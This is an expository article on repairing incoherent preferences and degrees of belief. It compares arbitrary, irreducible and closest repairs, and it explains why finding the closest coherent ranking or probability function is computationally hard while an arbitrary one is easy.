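# Minimal versus arbitrary repair of incoherent preferences and beliefs

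## Incoherent preferences and beliefs, and three ways to repair them

Preferences are incoherent when they run in a circle, so that no ranking of the options fits all of them. Degrees of belief are incoherent when they break the laws of probability. An agent can repair either kind of incoherence by changing its preferences or beliefs. Many different repairs would make the agent fully coherent, and they range from those that keep nearly everything it wanted or believed to those that keep almost nothing. Which repair an agent would make and how hard the better ones are to find matter for any agent, human or artificial, that can revise its own aims.

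### Preferences, cycles and rankings

The simplest kind of preference is pairwise, where the agent prefers one of two options to the other. Five options make 10 pairs, and n options make n(n − 1)/2. Preferences over all the pairs are coherent if they fit a single ranking, a list from best to worst on which the agent prefers each option to everything below it. Otherwise they contain a cycle, a chain of preferences that leads back to where it began. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives the example of a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she tastes no difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers three because she has a sweet tooth. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

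Language models may also have cyclic preferences. Mazeika and colleagues claimed in 2025 that large models have coherent preferences over arbitrary statements, and that these preferences become more coherent as models grow. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) gave that claim a harder test, using 100 "ladders", series of statements in which each tier should be preferable to the one below. A coherent model would choose a higher tier more often than a lower one when each is compared with the same 30 other statements. The results cast doubt on the earlier claim.

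Suppose an agent has five options, A, B, C, D and E. In every pair it prefers the letter that comes earlier in the alphabet, except that it prefers E to A. Nine of its ten preferences fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, but the tenth creates several cycles. For example, the agent prefers A to B, B to E and E to A, and there is a similar cycle with C or D in place of B.

A utility function gives each option a number so that the preferred option in every pair has the higher number. For the ranking A B C D E, the numbers 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 work. No utility function fits the agent's actual preferences, because A's number would have to exceed B's, B's would have to exceed E's, and E's would have to exceed A's, so A's number would have to be larger than itself.

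Decision theorists usually want to use the numbers to rank gambles as well, by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms under which such numbers exist. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z (transitivity). Mixing two gambles with a third in the same proportion doesn't change how it ranks them (independence). For any three gambles it ranks from best to worst, some mixture of the best and worst is as good as the middle one (continuity). A cycle of preferences among options with certain outcomes violates transitivity, and such options are enough to distinguish the kinds of repair.

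The standard objection to cyclic preferences is that a trader can use them as a money pump. Suppose the agent holds A. The trader offers E for A, then B for E, and the agent accepts both trades because it prefers E to A and B to E. The trader then offers A in exchange for B plus a fee. Since the agent prefers A to B, it accepts if the fee is small enough. It now holds A again but has less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle. In Gustafsson's version, a dean charges a new professor $20 for each swap among three job contracts, and has made $60 by the time the professor is back at the first contract.

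An agent with foresight escapes this particular series. It foresees that if it accepts B, it will pay to get A back and end with A minus the fee. It prefers E to that, so it takes the first trade and stops. *Money-Pump Arguments* gives a different series that exploits even this agent by putting the fee first. The agent holds A and may pay a small fee at once to keep it and end the trading. If it declines, the trader offers B, and accepting B also ends the trading. If it declines B, the trader offers E. The agent reasons backwards. At the last offer it would take E over A. Refusing B therefore means getting E, and it prefers B to E, so it would take B. Refusing to pay the fee therefore means getting B, and it prefers A minus the fee to B, so it pays to keep what it already had, even though it foresees the later offers.

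### Credences and the probability laws

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the laws of probability, which require that no credence fall below 0, that tautologies (the simplest logical truths) get credence 1, and that the credence that one or the other of two incompatible propositions is true equal the sum of the credences in each. The credences in a proposition and its negation must therefore add up to 1. Credences are coherent if they agree with at least one probability function, an assignment of probabilities that obeys all these laws. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives the example of a weather forecaster, whose credences in "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" must add up to the credence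 in "rainy". If the forecaster estimates the three separately, they can easily fail to add up.

Incoherent credences are open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The argument assumes that a person's credence in a claim is the price, in dollars, that she considers fair for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the example of a person with credence 0.5 that it will rain today and 0.6 that it will not. She pays $0.50 for the bet on rain and $0.60 for the bet against it. Exactly one of them pays out, so she spends $1.10 to receive $1. If her credences added up to less than 1, the bookmaker would buy the bets from her instead. A general theorem shows that a Dutch book exists for every violation of the laws of probability. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite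 set of bets at the agent's own prices guarantees a loss if her credences are coherent.

The loss is certain only if somebody places the bets and settles them. An agent can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bookmaker. Philosophers also dispute whether exposure to loss is itself a reason to change one's credences or preferences.

### Arbitrary, irreducible and closest repairs

An arbitrary repair ignores the original attitudes. In the five-option example, the agent might adopt reverse alphabetical order without consulting its preferences. The ranking E D C B A reverses nine of the agent's ten comparisons and keeps only E over A, by luck. "Arbitrary" describes how the agent chose the ranking, so an arbitrary repair can also happen to preserve more of the original preferences. A ranking drawn at random from the 120 possible ones reverses five comparisons on average, and has a 1 in 120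 chance of being A B C D E, which reverses only one.

A repair is irreducible if the agent could not put back any of the attitudes it gave up, alongside those it kept, without becoming incoherent again. The ranking B C D E A is irreducible. It reverses three comparisons, A over B, A over C and A over D, and the agent had to give up each of them once it kept E over A. Putting back A over B, for example, would restore a cycle, because the agent still prefers B to E and E to A. The agent has therefore given up nothing needlessly, yet its former favourite is now ranked last. The ranking E D C B A is not irreducible, because the agent could put back D over E, for example, without creating a cycle.

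An irreducible ranking can also reverse many comparisons. D E A B C is another irreducible ranking, and it reverses five, as many as a random ranking does on average.

A closest repair is a coherent set of attitudes that is as close as possible to the original on a stated measure of distance. For rankings, the natural measure is the number of reversed comparisons. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* uses a version of this measure that also covers agents with gaps in their preferences. A B C D E is the only closest repair by number of reversals. It reverses only E over A, and every ranking reverses at least one preference. Ties are common, though. The coffee drinker has three closest rankings, each reversing one of her three preferences.

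| Ranking | Comparisons reversed, of 10 | Irreducible | Place of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D E | 1 | yes | first |
| B C D E A | 3 | yes | last |
| E D C B A | 9 | no | last |

All three rankings are equally coherent. Each has a utility function, and a trader can pump none of them.

A faithful repair keeps what mattered in the original attitudes, though what mattered is disputed. The closest repair in this sense may not be the most faithful, because counting reversals gives every comparison the same weight. Suppose the agent cared deeply about preferring E to A and was nearly indifferent in the other nine comparisons. A B C D E reverses the one preference the agent cared about, so B C D E A is arguably the more faithful repair, even though it reverses three preferences.

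Credences allow the same kinds of repair. The person with 0.5 for rain and 0.6 for no rain could adopt 0.99 and 0.01 for no reason, which is arbitrary. She could keep the 0.5 and lower the 0.6 to 0.5, which is irreducible. Or she could adopt the closest coherent pair, which depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the squared changes, that pair is 0.45 and 0.55. Hess and Levine discuss several other measures, including binary Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that gives about 0.4495 and 0.5505. The difference is tiny here but need not be in other cases. A ranking with the fewest reversals is always irreducible, because if the agent could restore an original preference and stay coherent, the new ranking would have fewer reversals. The closest credences can fail to be irreducible, since 0.45 and 0.55 change both original credences when she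 could have kept either one.

### What "hard to find" means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, which here is the number of options, n. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Sorting the options alphabetically takes polynomial time, and so does counting how many comparisons a given ranking reverses. Trying every ranking takes more than polynomial time. Ten options have about 3.6 million rankings, and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, which a computer checking a billion per second would need about 77 years to try. Better methods take far fewer steps, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every input.

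Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time. Aaronson (2011) concedes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that this convention has odd consequences in extreme cases. A method that takes n to the power 10,000 steps counts as efficient, while one that takes 1.00000001 to the power n steps does not, though the second is far quicker in practice. He defends the convention because polynomial methods have so often turned out to be the usable ones.

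NP is the class of problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, however hard they are to find. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though nearly all complexity theorists assume that none does. Finding the ranking that reverses the fewest comparisons is NP-hard. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) recounts that this was long an open question before Alon, Conitzer, and Charbit and colleagues independently proved it.

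NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a method's worst-case running time as the longest it takes on any input of a given size. Many inputs to an NP-hard problem may still be easy. The closest repair for the five-option agent is obvious, and it would be hardly any harder to find for an agent with a thousand options and a single stray preference. The hard inputs have many interlocking cycles, where breaking one cycle with a small change means that another takes a large change to break. How closely the incoherence of real agents resembles those inputs is an empirical question that the proofs don't settle.

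### Value drift

The AI Alignment Forum's *Value Drift* page applies the term broadly, to any change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often one that nobody originally intended. For studying repair, it is more useful to define value drift narrowly, as a change in an agent's aims that its earlier attitudes did not call for. In this sense, a patient who stops wanting a medicine on learning that it does not work has changed a preference without drifting. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *value drift threat models* similarly describes drift as extending values to strange situations on grounds other than endorsement by current values. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, by Arike, Donoway and colleagues, uses the related term "goal drift" for an agent's tendency to deviate over time from its original objective, which can happen even if the agent's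 preferences were coherent all along.

The five-option agent had to reverse at least one of its ten preferences to remove its cycles. Moving to E D C B A would have reversed nine, which was almost as many as possible and far more than necessary. The ranking B C D E A is a less clear case. Each of its reversals was necessary given that the agent kept E over A, but nothing in the comparisons required the agent to keep that preference by reversing three others.

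*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* lists three ways in which a capable AI system might become coherent. Its designers might build it that way to avoid unpredictable behaviour. Competitors might exploit cycles in its preferences until it removed them. Or it might revise its own preferences to stop wasting resources and to make its future conduct easier to reason about. Exploitation, at least, pushes towards coherence of any kind, since a trader has no more success against an agent that ranks its options E D C B A than against one that ranks them A B C D E. If coherence is easy to achieve but fidelity to the original preferences is hard, the preferences of an agent that makes itself coherent will depend largely on whether it adopts the first coherent ranking it finds or searches for one close to the preferences it already has, and on how close it can get with the resources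 it has.

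## Proofs about preferences: any ranking is easy to find, the closest is hard

### Three easy methods

The quickest method is an arbitrary repair. The agent lists its n options in any order, which takes n steps, and it does not need to check whether its old preferences contain a cycle.

A second method suits preferences that have gaps but no cycles. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, juice to coffee and coffee to water, but has never compared tea with juice. It can extend these preferences to a full ranking by topological sort, which means repeatedly finding an option that no other remaining option beats and placing it next in the ranking. Here tea and juice come first, in either order, followed by coffee and then water, and both rankings preserve all the agent's original preferences. There is always such an option to find. If every remaining option were beaten by another, the agent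 could keep moving to a better one, and since the options are finite it would eventually return to one it had left, which would be a cycle. The number of steps is proportional to the number of options plus the number of comparisons.

When preferences contain cycles, an agent can repair them greedily. It goes through its comparisons one at a time and accepts each one unless it would close a cycle with those already accepted. A topological sort then turns the accepted comparisons into a ranking. The repair is always irreducible, because each rejected comparison would have closed a cycle with accepted ones. Testing a comparison means searching for a chain among the accepted ones, which takes at most about n² steps. There are at most n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so the whole repair takes at most about n⁴ steps.

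The order in which the agent considers its comparisons can change the result. If the five-option agent considers E over A last, it accepts the other nine comparisons, rejects that one and ends with A B C D E. If it considers E over A first and then the comparisons among B, C, D and E, it accepts them all. B, C and D then rank above A because they rank above E, so the agent rejects the three comparisons that put A above them and ends with B C D E A. If it starts with D over E, E over A, A over B and B over C, it has to reject five comparisons.

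If an agent has compared every pair of options, a ranking is irreducible exactly when the agent prefers each option to the one immediately below it, which is quick to check. If the agent instead prefers the lower of two neighbouring options, swapping them restores that preference and changes no other comparison. If the agent prefers each option to the next, those preferences form a chain from top to bottom, and restoring any reversed comparison would complete a cycle with part of the chain. Nine of the 120 rankings of A, B, C, D and E are irreducible. One reverses one comparison, four reverse three, two reverse four and two reverse five. If the agent takes its ten comparisons in random order, greedy repair reaches A B C D E about 57% of the time.

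### Why the closest ranking is hard to find

Preferences form a directed graph, with a dot for each option and an arrow from the preferred option in each pair to the other. A feedback arc set is a set of arrows that includes at least one from every cycle. Removing those arrows leaves no cycles, so a topological sort can then produce a ranking. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proves that removing the smallest possible feedback arc set and then sorting yields all the closest rankings and no others, even when the original preferences have gaps.

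Richard Karp included the feedback arc set problem in his 1972 list of 21 NP-complete problems, meaning problems that are both in NP and NP-hard. The proof starts from another hard problem, vertex cover. Suppose a museum's corridors meet at junctions, and we want to post as few guards as possible at the junctions so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. The proof turns any such museum into an agent with incoherent preferences, as follows.

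For each junction J, the agent has two options, J1 and J2, and prefers J1 to J2. For each corridor between junctions J and K, it also prefers J2 to K1 and K2 to J1. Every corridor therefore produces a cycle, from J1 to J2 to K1 to K2 and back to J1. Giving up the preference for J1 over J2 corresponds to posting a guard at J.

If the guards cover every corridor, giving up the corresponding preferences breaks every cycle, because any cycle runs through both options of one junction and then both options of a neighbouring one. Conversely, suppose the agent breaks all its cycles by giving up a set of preferences that includes a corridor preference, such as J2 over K1. The agent prefers K1 only to K2, so every cycle that reaches K1 goes on to K2, and the agent could give up K1 over K2 instead. After all such exchanges, the set is no larger and corresponds to guards who cover every corridor. The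 smallest number of preferences to give up is therefore the smallest number of guards. For example, a triangular museum with three junctions needs two guards, and the matching agent, with six options and nine preferences, must give up two. A polynomial-time method for finding closest rankings would therefore also solve vertex cover.

The agent in this proof has left many pairs of options uncompared. In the triangular case, it has compared only nine of fifteen pairs. *Ranking Tournaments* (Noga Alon, 2006) proves that the problem stays NP-hard even when the agent has compared every pair. A tournament is a graph with one arrow between every two dots, like the results of a competition in which everyone plays everyone. The proof replaces each option with a large group of copies and fills the gaps with comparisons so evenly balanced that every ranking reverses about half of them. Because that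 number is nearly the same for every ranking, finding the closest one still requires solving the original hard problem.

### Exact search

An agent with few options can find its closest ranking exactly without trying every ranking. The standard technique is dynamic programming. For each set of options, the agent works out the fewest reversals needed to rank that set alone. A single option needs none. For a larger set, the agent tries each member in last place. Putting an option last reverses every preference for it over another member, and the agent adds the number of these reversals to the fewest needed for the remaining members, which it has already worked out. The smallest total is the fewest reversals needed for the whole set.

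This saves work because the number of preferences reversed by putting an option last doesn't depend on how the agent orders the options above it. For the five-option agent, putting E last reverses only the preference for E over A, and A, B, C and D need no reversals among themselves, so the total is one. With n options there are 2ⁿ sets, each with up to n candidates for last place and up to n comparisons per candidate, so the method takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps.

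| Options | Possible rankings | Steps by dynamic programming | Time at a billion steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 4.2 × 10⁸ | 0.4 seconds |
| 40 | 8.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 20 days |
| 60 | 8.3 × 10⁸¹ | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 130,000 years |

With 60 options the agent would also have to store about a billion billion intermediate answers.

Many agents with more than 60 options can still find their closest ranking by splitting the options into groups. If an agent has compared every pair, its options fall into groups such that any two options in the same group lie on a common cycle, and all the preferences between any two groups point the same way. The agent can rank each group separately, then combine the rankings by placing preferred groups higher. This makes it easy to find the closest ranking of a thousand options if no group has more than 20 members.

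The difficulty also depends more on the number of reversals needed than on the number of options. *Kernels for Feedback Arc Set In Tournaments* (Bessy, Fomin and colleagues, 2009) shows how to shrink the problem in polynomial time when every pair has a comparison. If k reversals are enough to remove the cycles, the method leaves an equivalent problem with only slightly more than 2k options. For example, an agent that has a thousand options and needs ten reversals is left with little more than 20 options to rank, which takes about a second. *Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) gives exact polynomial-time methods for another special class of tournaments. In that class, the fewest reversals needed always equals the largest number of cycles that share no arrows, and the same holds when the arrows carry weights.

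Even an exact search may not settle which ranking to adopt, because several can be equally close. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* counts the closest rankings for every possible set of preferences over up to five options, including sets with gaps or indifference. The average was 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. In random samples, it was about 18 for six options and 36 for seven. Gaps account for some of these ties, since an agent with no preferences is equally close to every ranking.

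### How close a fast method can get

An agent that can't find the closest ranking might settle for one that is nearly as close. It can easily find one that keeps at least half of its comparisons, because every comparison agrees with either a given ranking or its reverse. The agent can pick any ranking, count the comparisons that agree with it, and reverse it if fewer than half do. If the five-option agent started with E D C B A, it would reverse it to A B C D E.

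For preferences with gaps, a much better guarantee may be impossible. Guruswami, Manokaran and Raghavendra's *Beating the Random Ordering Is Hard* (2008) shows that, if the unique games conjecture holds, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a ranking that keeps noticeably more than half of an agent's comparisons, even when some ranking keeps nearly all of them, say 99%. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. According to the conjecture, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can.

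Theorists have not proved the conjecture. *How to Play Unique Games against a Semi-Random Adversary* (2011) reports that nobody had found a polynomial-time method for these puzzles or identified a specific family of hard ones. At the time, the result about rankings was also not known to follow from more standard assumptions. Those assumptions do support weaker limits. For example, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 65/66 of the comparisons that the best ranking keeps.

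A guarantee about how many comparisons an agent keeps can hide large differences in how many it reverses. If the closest ranking reverses 1% of the comparisons and another reverses 50%, the second keeps about half as many as the first but reverses fifty times as many. *Tight Localizations of Feedback Sets* (Hecht, Gonciarz and Horvát, 2020) cites a result that, unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time method, no polynomial-time method can always stay within about 1.36 times the fewest reversals. If the unique games conjecture holds, no such method can guarantee any fixed multiple. These limits concern the worst case, and in the paper's own tests its method never reversed more than twice the minimum. Hecht and colleagues designed the method for large graphs with few arrows per dot, such as those used in circuit testing.

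Agents that have compared every pair can get much better guarantees. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's *How to Rank with Few Errors* (2007) gave a polynomial-time approximation scheme for this case. The agent chooses a tolerance, such as 5%, and the method finds a ranking that reverses at most 5% more comparisons than the closest one does. If the closest ranking reverses fewer than 20 comparisons, the method finds a closest ranking, because 5% of a number below 20 is less than one reversal. The running time is polynomial for any fixed tolerance, but it rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks.

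An agent that lacks some comparisons can't get the same guarantee by inventing them. The 5% would then apply to a total that includes reversals of invented comparisons, which could far outnumber the reversals of real ones.

For some agents, however, even the closest ranking keeps little more than half of what they preferred. *Dominant tournament families* (2020) cites Joel Spencer's theorem that, when every pair of n options has a comparison, the number the closest ranking reverses is below half by a margin that grows at least as fast as n to the power 1.5. The number of pairs grows faster, as n², so the guaranteed margin shrinks as a share of the total. Some agents do hardly better than this guarantee. If an agent with very many options had settled each comparison by tossing a coin, its closest ranking would almost certainly reverse nearly half of them, and an arbitrary ranking would be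 almost as close. Finding the closest ranking therefore helps most when an agent's preferences are already nearly coherent, and it is also easiest when only a few reversals are needed.

### Taking the strongest preferences first

Greedy repair must consider the comparisons in some order, and an agent could start with those it feels most strongly about. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, developed a method of this kind while helping patients with cancer of the larynx choose between surgery and radiotherapy. A person chooses between the two options in each pair an odd number of times, usually three or five, and the method treats the consistency of her choices as a measure of the strength of her preference.

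The method first accepts every preference that was the same each time she chose. If these form a cycle, it stops, and Maas and colleagues recommend reconsidering the data, because the cycle may reflect what she really prefers. Otherwise it adds the remaining preferences from strongest to weakest. After each addition it fills in whatever transitivity implies, which may reverse some of the weaker preferences not yet added. The procedure takes about n⁴ steps.

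Maas and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who had a true ranking but sometimes chose against it. With three repetitions of each choice, it found a closest ranking 97% of the time for five options, 82% for eleven and 50% for fifteen. The fall is partly due to how the options were spaced. The best and worst options had fixed values and the others were spread between them, so adding options made neighbours harder to tell apart. By the formula in the paper, a simulated person picked the better of two neighbouring options about 85% of the time with five options, but only about 62% with fifteen. Every simulated person also had a coherent ranking behind their choices, which may not be true of an agent whose preferences are actually circular.

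Of the eight patients who completed the real comparisons, three had cyclic preferences. Maas and colleagues judged one of these three too inconsistent for the method. For the other two, the method found closest rankings, each with four reversals. One of those two patients had twelve options connected by cycles in a single group.

Minimising reversals was not the only aim. In one of their examples, a person chooses among w, x, y and z three times per pair. She picks z over w every time, but picks w over x and w over y only two times out of three. The closest ranking is w x y z, which reverses only z over w. The method gives x y z w, which reverses the two preferences she expressed inconsistently and keeps the one she expressed every time.

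Another example, suggested by a referee, shows how badly the same policy can go wrong. A person chooses eleven times between each pair of 101 options. She has a perfectly stable ranking of the first hundred. The last option, w, beats the top one by seven choices to four but loses to each of the other 99 by six to five. The method accepts the slightly stronger preference for w over the top option before the 99 weaker preferences against w. This places w above every other option and reverses all 99 of those preferences. Maas and colleagues concede that this result seems questionable, but expect such cases to be rare.

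### Withdrawing preferences one at a time

An agent might prefer to repair conflicts as they arise, without ranking everything at once. *Efficient minimal preference change*, by Alechina, Liu and Logan, studies an agent that may leave pairs uncompared but always accepts what follows from its preferences by transitivity. In the paper's example, Alice prefers apples to oranges and pears, and prefers both of these to bananas, so she prefers apples to bananas. She then learns that bananas are much healthier than apples and comes to prefer bananas to apples.

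Alice has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas, but it still follows from her other preferences by way of oranges and by way of pears. She can break both routes by giving up her preferences for apples over oranges and apples over pears, or those for oranges over bananas and pears over bananas. Either way she loses two more preferences, which is the fewest possible because the two routes have no preference in common. The general method is to list every option that lies between the two in question and give up the preference on one side of each. This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of options.

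Withdrawing several preferences at once while giving up as few as possible is NP-hard. Alechina and colleagues prove this by a reduction from the multicut problem, which asks for the fewest links to cut in a network to disconnect every listed pair of points. The difficulty comes from choices that seem equally good when the agent considers one preference at a time. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, and wants to withdraw both X over Z and X over Y. To withdraw X over Z, it must also give up either X over Y or Y over Z, so it loses two preferences either way. If it gives up Y over Z, it must still withdraw X over Y, and it loses all three. If it gives up X over Y instead, both withdrawals are done and it loses only two.

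The number of combinations to consider can grow exponentially with the number of preferences to withdraw. The problem is easy when those preferences fall into separate chains or clusters that share no options, because the order of withdrawal then makes no difference. Otherwise, an agent that fixes each conflict as it arises with the smallest possible change can end up withdrawing more than it had to.

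### Preferences that apply to many cases

The methods above assume that an agent holds each comparison separately. Many real preferences are more like rules, such as preferring white wine to red if the main course is fish. One rule can settle many comparisons between complete meals, and two rules may settle the same comparison. *Eliminating Inconsistencies among CP-Theory Qualitative Preferences* (Rauer, Basu et al., 2026) studies how to remove cycles from sets of such rules, which might come from several agents with conflicting preferences. Even checking whether a set of rules is coherent is PSPACE-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP, because the number of complete outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features. An agent that adopts an arbitrary ranking never needs to make this check.

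Two natural measures of how much a repair changes are the number of rules the agent discards and the number of comparisons between outcomes that disappear as a result. Rauer and colleagues show that minimising either one is NP-complete in the size of the graph of outcomes. Minimising one also leads to different repairs from minimising the other. In their tests on the simpler type of rule, the repairs that lost the fewest comparisons discarded 1.61 times as many rules, on average, as the repairs that discarded the fewest. The repairs that discarded the fewest rules lost only 1.06 times as many comparisons as necessary. With a richer type of rule, the ratios were 1.56 and 1.3.

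Despite the hardness result, Rauer and colleagues solved all their test cases exactly with integer programming, a general technique for optimising over whole numbers. The largest cases had nine features with two possible values each, about 470 rules and about 4,000 comparisons. The program solved each of these in under 90 seconds, but it took more than 10,000 seconds to find the fewest comparisons to remove when it ignored the rules. One explanation they offer is that a single contradiction between two rules produces many similar cycles, and discarding one rule breaks them all.

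### Distances that are easy to minimise

Finding the closest coherent preferences can become easy when distance is measured by something other than the number of reversals. Suppose each of the agent's preferences has a strength, and the agent wants utilities whose differences match those strengths as closely as possible. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method for this, now known as HodgeRank. It chooses the utilities that minimize the sum of squared errors, where the error for each pair the agent has compared is the difference between the two utilities minus the strength of the preference.

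The solution comes from a set of linear equations, one for each option. Take an agent that prefers A to B by 2, B to C by 2, and C to A by 1. Each option has a net strength, which is the total strength of the preferences for it minus the total strength of those against it. For A this is 2 − 1 = 1, for B it is 2 − 2 = 0, and for C it is 1 − 2 = −1. The sum of squares is smallest when, for each option, the differences between its utility and the other two add up to its net strength. If a, b and c are the utilities, this means

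2a − b − c = 1

2b − a − c = 0

2c − a − b = −1

These equations determine only the differences between utilities, because adding the same number to all three changes nothing. The usual convention is to make the utilities sum to zero. *An Application of HodgeRank to Online Peer Assessment* (2018), which ranks students by the grades they give one another, gets the same result by choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares. With a + b + c = 0, the first equation becomes 3a = 1, and the utilities are then 1/3 for A, 0 for B and −1/3 for C. For n options there are n equations, which Gaussian elimination solves in about n³ steps.

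The new utilities give the ranking A B C, which reverses only the weakest preference, C over A. But A now beats B by only 1/3 instead of 2, and B beats C by the same reduced margin. The original strengths around the cycle add up to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, but the differences between utilities around any cycle must add up to 0, so the least-squares solution subtracts 5/3 from each preference. The squares of the original strengths add up to 9, and those of the new differences to only 2/3, about 7% of the original. Jiang and colleagues check the ranking by the size of the part that the utilities don't explain. If it is large, as it is here, they conclude that the data may have no reasonable overall ranking.

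This loss of strength comes from squaring, which penalises one large change more than several small ones. Jiang and colleagues also consider minimising the sum of the absolute changes, which is less sensitive to outliers. An agent can do this in polynomial time by linear programming. In the example, all solutions that remove a total of 5 without strengthening any of the three preferences are equally good by this measure. One of these gives A, B and C the utilities 2, 0 and −2, which keeps the first two preferences at full strength and gives up only the third.

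Even when preferences have strengths, finding the ranking that reverses the least total strength is NP-hard, because counting reversals is the special case in which every strength is equal. HodgeRank is fast because utilities can vary continuously. A small adjustment can improve any utilities that are not yet the best, so a search can't get stuck. Jiang and colleagues show that if every strength and every fitted difference has to be 1 or −1, minimising their sum of squares becomes Kemeny optimisation, an NP-hard problem from voting theory. The possible answers are then separate rankings, and a ranking that no small change improves may still be far from the best.

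The easier method may give a less decisive answer, or one that reverses more preferences. If the five-option agent gives every preference a strength of 1, each option's utility is its wins minus its losses, divided by five. A and B both get 0.4, C gets 0, and D and E both get −0.4. The agent preferred A to B and D to E, but the new utilities make it indifferent within each pair. It must accept these ties or break them in some other way.

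Suppose an agent prefers A to B by 1, B to C by 1, and C to A by 5. The least-squares utilities are −4/3 for A, 0 for B and 4/3 for C, which give the ranking C B A. This reverses two of the three preferences, though one reversal would have been enough. The agent could restore A over B and have the coherent ranking C A B, so the least-squares ranking is not irreducible either. Least squares reverses both weak preferences because this fits the strong one more closely.

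## Proofs about beliefs: any probability function is easy to find, the closest is hard

### Believing in a single possible world

Making its credences coherent takes an agent only a little more computation than making its preferences coherent. Suppose its beliefs are about propositions built with "and", "or" and "not" from basic ones, such as "it will rain" and "the train will be late". An assignment makes each basic proposition true or false, and so describes one possible world as far as these propositions go. The agent picks any assignment, works out which of its propositions are true under it, and adopts credence 1 in those and 0 in the rest. The new credences are coherent because they agree with the probability function that gives this one world probability 1. The number of steps is proportional to the total length of the propositions.

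An agent with credence 0.4 in A, 0.8 in B and 0.6 in "A and B" is incoherent, because A is true whenever "A and B" is true and so can't be less probable. If the agent picks the truth assignment that makes both A and B true, its new credences are 1, 1 and 1. If it picks the one that makes only B true, they are 0, 1 and 0. Either repair is arbitrary and leaves the agent certain about everything it was unsure of before.

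Less extreme arbitrary repairs take little more computation. The agent could pick ten assignments, give each a probability of 0.1, and set its credence in each proposition to the share of the ten that make it true.

Spreading belief evenly over all the assignments is much harder, though it may look like the most neutral choice. A hundred basic propositions have about 10³⁰ assignments. The agent's credence in a proposition would have to equal the fraction of assignments that make it true. Finding that fraction means counting those assignments, and no known polynomial-time method does this for every proposition. Even deciding whether the fraction is more than half is PP-complete, and *Phase transitions of PP-complete satisfiability problems* describes PP-complete problems as very probably harder than NP-complete ones. But an agent that doesn't need perfect evenness can draw a thousand assignments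 at random and spread its belief evenly over those. Its credences will be exactly coherent, and each will usually be within about 0.03 of the true fraction.

### Keeping some beliefs certain

An agent may want to stay certain of some propositions, such as the rules of a game, while accepting any credences in the others. It can then no longer pick an arbitrary truth assignment, because it might make a rule false. If a probability function gives every rule probability 1, all the rules are true in every world with positive probability. The agent therefore has to find an assignment that makes all the rules true, if there is one. This is the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem. *A Geometric Presentation of Probabilistic Satisfiability* (2010) uses this argument to show that testing credences for coherence is NP-hard.

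Preferences don't have this problem. An agent can quickly check for cycles among the preferences it insists on keeping and, if there are none, use topological sort to extend them to a complete ordering. No known method can check propositions for conflicts that quickly in every case.

### The closest repair as a projection

The agent's credences in A, B and "A and B" can serve as the coordinates of a point, (0.4, 0.8, 0.6). Each possible world also has a point, with 1 for every true proposition and 0 for every false one. That point is (1, 1, 1) if A and B are both true, (1, 0, 0) if only A is true, (0, 1, 0) if only B is true, and (0, 0, 0) if neither is true.

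Credences are coherent exactly when their point is a weighted average of the points for the possible worlds, where the weights are the worlds' probabilities. Predd, Osherson and colleagues prove this in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) and credit the result to the statistician Bruno de Finetti. These weighted averages fill a solid shape called the convex hull of the points, which here is a tetrahedron with one world at each corner.

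Hess and Levine describe the same tetrahedron by its four faces, using "warm" and "rainy" for A and B. Each face corresponds to an inequality. The credence in "A and B" must be at least 0, at most the credence in A, and at most the credence in B. The sum of the credences in A and B, minus the credence in "A and B", must be at most 1. The agent violates only the requirement that the credence in "A and B" be at most the credence in A.

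The closest repair by squared distance is the point of the solid nearest to the agent's own point, called its projection. The agent raises its credence in A and lowers its credence in "A and B" by equal amounts until they meet. The result is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.5 for "A and B", at a squared distance of 0.1² + 0² + 0.1² = 0.02. These credences give probability 0.5 to the world where A and B are both true, 0.3 to the one where only B is true, and 0.2 to the one where neither is.

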